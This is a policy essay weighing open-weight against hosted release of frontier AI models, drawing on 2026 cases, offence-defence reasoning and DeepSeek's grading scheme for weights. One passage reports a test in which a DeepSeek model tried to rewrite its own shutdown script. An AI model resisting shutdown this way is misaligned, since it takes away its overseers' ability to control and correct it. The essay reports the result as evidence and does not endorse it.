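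The resellers matter for Commey's argument because they sell access to hosted models to people who could never steal weights. The calculation assumes opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes. In late 2026 they could already download a capable model or buy illicit access to a hosted one, so publishing another model of similar ability would add far less than 100 points. The assumption is more realistic for a model much more capable than anything on sale, as Mythos Preview was in April. If the developer withholds the model entirely, rather than only its weights, attackers can't buy resold access to it.

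Withdrawing attack software after publication achieves little, and the same applies to model weights. ARTEX, the attack framework that the NCSC saw most often, was once on GitHub. Researchers later found 8,427 of its control consoles exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after ARTEX was removed from GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

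### The balance between attack and defence

Whether wider access to a model makes people safer depends on what attackers and defenders can each do with it. Security researchers call this the balance of offence and defence. In software, both sides use the same skill. Attackers have the easier job in some ways, because they need only one weak point and don't have to care what else an attack breaks. Defenders have to protect every system and check that a patch doesn't stop the business from running. But one good patch can protect millions of machines, and defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it.

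NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* relays the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that AI makes attacks easier in the near term but could greatly improve defences later. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, has warned of a "patch wave", in which organisations will have to install a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years.

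Most of the recent attacks didn't need new flaws. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that none of the weaknesses in the incidents it had seen were new, and that the change was in the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) similarly describes a framework that exploits already patched flaws without human input. An organisation that hasn't installed existing updates needs somebody to install them, and would gain little from a model that can find new flaws.

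This weakens the claim that defenders need every powerful model as soon as possible. It also weakens the case for long delays, since a delay doesn't help organisations that won't patch during it. In Commey's results, publishing at once with safeguards came out best in 26.8% of the settings where broad participation added least to defence, and in 60.4% of those where it added most. The White House's Gold Eagle programme, announced in July, aims to help defenders act on AI-discovered flaws by checking reports of them and passing them to the right organisations, but it has published no figures on how many flaws get fixed.

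### Why biology may differ

Anthropic doubts that wider access favours defenders mainly because biological defences take so long. The company cites Operation Warp Speed, the crash programme for Covid vaccines, as evidence that even the best response takes years. The window formula shows how much less a head start could help here than in cybersecurity. Suppose a biological defence takes four years on average (m = 0.25) and attackers find a substitute at the same rate as before (s = 0.95). A one-year window would then succeed about 15% of the time, and an unlimited one only 21%.

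Withholding a model may not much delay a state with a weapons programme, which already has experts and laboratories. It would most affect small groups and individuals who lack that expertise and have nowhere else to get it. Opportunistic cyberattackers cause many separate losses, most of which the victims can recover from, but one successful biological attack could start a pandemic. In Commey's calculations, controlled access does best in such cases, where misuse is severe and substitutes are few.

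Restricting a model may also hinder defenders less in biology than in software. Hundreds of thousands of organisations and volunteers maintain software, and no company could vet them all. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines or study dangerous pathogens, and most belong to institutions that a developer can identify. The developer could therefore give many of them access to a hosted model without publishing its weights, although laboratories in poorer countries might be left out.

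How much a model would help an attacker is less certain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites two studies and notes that they seem to disagree. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no statistically significant improvement in plans for a biological attack when people used a language model. In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey, at the research organisation RAND, found that current models could guide users through technical steps in developing a biological weapon. Models had improved between the two studies, but the studies also used different methods and measured different things, so they don't show how much of the difference in results came from better models. A model can explain the materials and practical skills an attacker would need, but it can't supply them.

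## Which lessons carry over from hosted models to open weights

Both sides in the dispute over open weights appeal to earlier releases. Some people cite the models that developers held back and conclude that the weights of equally capable models should stay private. Others argue that publishing weights must also be safe, because anyone can now use very capable hosted models and no catastrophe has followed.

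### The cases side by side

| Case | What was held back | Who decided | Measured against a threshold? | Reversible? | Hardware the user needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger weights, for up to nine months | OpenAI | No | Only for versions not yet out | One graphics chip | Students published a close substitute first |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, from all but approved researchers | Meta | No | Not after the leak | One chip for the smallest version | Leaked in about a week |
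| gpt-oss, 2025 | Nothing | OpenAI | Yes, below High after retraining | Only before publication | One 80-gigabyte accelerator | Published after the tests |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General hosted access, for nine weeks | Anthropic | Tested, but no threshold required withholding | Yes | None | Partners found thousands of flaws, and many stayed unpatched |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Hosted access, for up to 18 days | US government | No public measurement | Yes | None | Access returned with a new classifier |
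| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Weights, for eleven days | Moonshot | Outside tests, with no stated threshold | Only before publication | Eight of the newest accelerators | Published four days after the test results |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The most advanced cyber functions | OpenAI | Yes, Critical | Yes | None | Public hosted access within days |

OpenAI measured gpt-oss and Astra against a written threshold and released both. It published the weights of gpt-oss, which fell below High, and kept Astra, which reached Critical, on its own servers. No developer in the seven cases refused to publish weights because a test showed that the model had crossed a threshold, so any precedent for that decision must come from cases that differ from it in some way.

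### The argument from precedent

Written out in full, the argument for restricting weights has five premises:

1. Developers judged a certain capability, C, too dangerous for general access.
2. Their judgement was sound.
3. Publishing the weights of a model with capability C is at least as risky as offering it to everyone as a hosted model.
4. Restricting the weights would actually delay misuse.
5. The benefits of the restriction would exceed its costs.

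Therefore, developers or governments should restrict the weights of models with capability C.

Earlier release decisions matter because there is usually no proof that the benefits of restricting a model outweigh the drawbacks. A developer's judgement about a similar danger is some evidence of how large those benefits might be.

### What the developers judged too dangerous

Claude Mythos Preview fits the argument best, since Anthropic withheld it from the public because of a specific ability to attack browsers and operating systems. OpenAI called its decision on GPT-2 an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. In June 2026 the government restricted Fable even though its developer objected and thought the danger was minor.

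Anthropic withheld Mythos but said that its policy did not require it to. The case is therefore a precedent for a company using its discretion. Zhang uses it to illustrate a company withholding a model that has crossed a high threshold, but it does not show that a threshold caused the decision.

Nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic sold the public a model of the same class, Fable, with classifiers in place, and OpenAI later did much the same with Astra. So Anthropic's judgement in April was that this hacking ability was too dangerous to offer widely with the safeguards then available. On that reading, the precedent applies more strongly to open weights, because a downloaded model never has its host's classifiers. Anthropic's reason for waiting still applied to published weights after Fable's launch in June.

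### How sound the judgement was

The evidence that Mythos Preview had dangerous hacking abilities is fairly good. Mozilla fixed hundreds of real vulnerabilities that the model had found, and outside testers saw it take over a weakly defended network by itself. They confirmed less than Anthropic claimed, but enough to justify a nine-week restriction. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated in hindsight, although the company had less evidence to work with.

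A host can easily lift a restriction, so restricting a model can be a sound decision even when the danger is unproven. Developers may also find it harder in future to establish whether a danger is real. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic also warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be impossible. Opus 4.6 was nevertheless on public sale. A developer publishing open weights would have had to settle that doubt before release.

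The 2026 restrictions also all concerned hacking or espionage. No developer in the table withheld a model because of what it could do in biology, so the cases offer no direct precedent for biological risks, where a mistake might kill the most people.

### Sharing a tool and sharing a file

The claim that publishing a model is at least as risky as hosting it rests mainly on how the two kinds of release work. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes a model as both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. A host can let people use the tool without giving them the information, which Shevlane calls structured access. This requires limits on what people do with the model, and further limits that stop them from altering or rebuilding it to escape the first ones. For example, a company that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients can turn away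 customers who plan to use it for that, and leave the medical knowledge in the model for everyone else.

A publisher can only choose which information to release, and Shevlane argues that no choice allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online could use the model for anything, while the rest couldn't use it at all. Shevlane puts GPT-2 in the same category because its smaller versions were worse at all writing, not only at propaganda. By this reasoning, GPT-2 is a poor guide to what a hosted restriction like Anthropic's can achieve.

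A test of a DeepSeek model gives an idea of how much a host's safeguards can matter. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. Somebody who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails. The test concerned a model resisting control, so the guardrails' effect on deliberate misuse could be larger or smaller.

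Precedent supports the claim that only a host can take a model back. Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days when critics pointed out risks such as disinformation, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce sexual abuse images of children. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the model was eventually pulled but still circulates.

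Publishing could still be less risky than hosting if few people can run the model. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026) argues that deploying a model like Mythos requires the weights, software that gives the model suitable tools, and a great deal of computing power. It guessed that leading closed models had 3 to 5 trillion parameters, while the largest open ones had about 1 trillion. This is a fair objection to treating a download as equivalent to a working attack. But Kimi K3 appeared three months later with 2.8 trillion parameters, and people without the hardware could soon pay a hosting company to run it.

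The comparison must also use the same model at the same point in time, because patches or filtered training data may reduce the danger before the weights are released.

### Who could get the capability anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether attackers would obtain dangerous knowledge even if researchers didn't publish it. They expect publication to help attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Releasing weights widens that zone, because weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model. A criminal group that could never build K3 may be able to rent 16 chips and run it.

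The delays varied widely across these cases. LLaMA's restriction lasted about a week, while a close substitute for GPT-2 took at least six months to appear. More than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, K3 still couldn't complete a browser attack. Withholding a model seems to delay access for months when the model is well ahead of its rivals and few people have its files.

However, delaying access may not have delayed misuse. Nobody has identified an attacker who did less damage because they had to wait for Mythos Preview. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that restricting one model doesn't contain the capability. That fits the June order, since eight other models could write the exploit that had caused the alarm, but it fits April much less well, because no downloadable model came close then.

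The most capable attackers may be impossible to delay, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by them alone. A state agency might be able to train its own model when thousands of less capable people could not. The argument from precedent requires only that a restriction delay enough of these less capable people to matter.

Shevlane and Dafoe would also disregard the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, or that most of it has already been published. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This test suits a government, whose rule applies to every developer it can reach. It is too strict for a single company when an equivalent model is already available, but the company should give less weight to a release it only expects from a rival, because the prediction may be wrong.

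### Costs and benefits that nobody measured

None of the cases shows that restricting weights does more good than harm. The benefit would be the attacks it prevented, which nobody can count. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework doesn't settle the question either, because it deliberately leaves out the benefits of publishing that are unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and economic growth.

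Their framework does help show where a delay is most useful. They compare fields by how easily defenders can act on what they learn. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. When a researcher revealed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. For some viruses, such as HIV, there was no vaccine.

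In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI's risks, like flaws in physical locks, would be harder to fix than software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of cases. But the most dangerous models of 2026 can be used to attack software, where defenders benefit most from a few months' notice. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is therefore better evidence for briefly delaying the release of similar weights than for permanently banning it.

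The harms of restricting access are easier to see than the benefits but just as hard to add up. The R Street Institute argues that the 18-day shutdown in June helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models. Withholding weights doesn't have to cut people off as completely as a shutdown does. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. A developer that withholds weights can still offer hosted or API access, and can publish its test results and a description of the training data.

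Critics object that structured access gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets people use it as they like, but gives them no say in how others use it. Wide availability also does not always help the weak, since an employer can use AI to monitor workers who cannot monitor the employer in return. Shevlane argues that if users are to have a say, governments or independent bodies must help set the rules of access. That is a good answer in principle, but it describes few actual cases. Users could neither use the models as they liked nor help set the rules when Anthropic chose its own partners in April, or when a cabinet secretary approved a list in June that he could change at any time.

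### The opposite argument

The argument that hosted releases show open releases to be safe also has several steps:

1. Companies have given the public hosted access to highly capable models.
2. No catastrophe has followed.
3. The public can therefore have those capabilities safely.
4. Publishing the weights would give the public the same capabilities.

Therefore, publishing the weights would be safe.

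Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and Astra in September, and the public can also use GPT-6.2 Astra. Criminals have misused hosted models, but no hosted model is known to have caused a catastrophe.

This is a short record from which to infer safety. If each release had an independent one-in-three chance of leading to catastrophe, three releases would still pass without one about 30% of the time. If the chance were 3% per release, 20 releases would more likely than not pass without a catastrophe, but 3% is far too high for an event that might kill thousands.

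A larger problem is that the public never had access to all of the models' capabilities. Fable's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on a set of hacking tests, and OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group. A few months without reported harm could mean that the capabilities are harmless or that the safeguards worked. Published weights would come without those safeguards, so the record would support publishing them only if the capabilities themselves are harmless.

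Evidence from hosted models is more useful for abilities that hosts leave unrestricted, such as translation and ordinary programming. Millions of people have already used those abilities freely, so a downloadable model would change less. But hosts could still monitor and close accounts, which may have discouraged some misuse.

People sometimes cite the record of open-weight models instead, which is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on a host. Transformer found few concrete examples of DeepSeek's models causing serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks, but thought that V3.2, the version it discussed, was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Much of the older record also consists of weak models. Solaiman found that from 2018 to 2022 developers tended to openly release language models with fewer than six billion parameters and to keep more powerful ones closed.

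Özcan and colleagues write that the absence of catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". This is slightly overstated, since years of wide use without disaster are some evidence that the models people used are safe, though very little evidence about a more capable model. They are more convincing when they say that a developer should open a model because it has demonstrated the model's safety, not because of precedent.

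### What weakens both arguments

Seven cases are too few to show how often restriction or openness works, and they are not a representative sample. Commey, who compares the timing of five releases, makes the same point about them. Such comparisons include famous decisions but miss models that companies quietly shelved. Outsiders learned of the OpenAI research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion only because it got out.

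Developers also choose much of what outsiders see of a hosted model. When Fable 5 first went on sale, Anthropic notified users whenever a flagged request was passed to an older model, except in cases of suspected distillation. Those requests were switched without notice, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on June 11. Anyone with the hardware can examine an open-weight model for as long as they like, so its faults are more likely to be found. Its misuse is more likely to be missed, because abuse is easier to detect on a hosted model.

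Commercial motives make release decisions harder to interpret, since withholding a model and publishing it can both be good for business. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* considers mandatory testing defensible in principle, but notes that a rich laboratory can afford it more easily than a small open-source team. Test results therefore deserve more weight than a company's decision to withhold or publish a model.

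There is also no comparison case. Nobody can observe what would have happened in April 2026 if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview. K3 was released in both hosted and downloadable form, but the releases were only eleven days apart, which is too short a time to compare the misuse of each.

Precedents also go out of date as substitutes appear. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By December 2026, one estimate of the lag on general benchmarks was three months. The two figures measure different things, but a restriction that made sense under the longer lag could be nearly useless under the shorter one. Commey recommends reconsidering a release decision when comparable foreign weights appear, when running costs fall sharply, when people remove a model's safeguards, or when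 defenders fail to put promised protections in place.

### Approving the weights separately

DeepSeek published a policy on December 3, 2026 under which approval to host a model does not automatically cover publishing its weights, ChinaTechNews reports. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), every model DeepSeek plans to publish will be tested without the hosted service's guardrails. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the model gets a separate grade in each area.

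| Grade | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the hosted frontier | Further analysis against fixed red lines, strict mitigation and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the hosted frontier | Committee approval, and evidence of a sufficient margin below the red lines |

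This approach avoids the main mistake in each argument by requiring DeepSeek to test the weights it would publish. A successful hosted release isn't enough to permit publication, and a model isn't automatically barred because it equals the best hosted ones.

The grades still have the ratchet problem, because a stronger release from Moonshot could move a DeepSeek model from L2 to L1, where it would no longer need the committee's approval. The committee members who decide whether the margin is sufficient will mostly work for the company that wants to publish the model. There are at least seven of them, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and the committee invites outside experts only when it sees a need.
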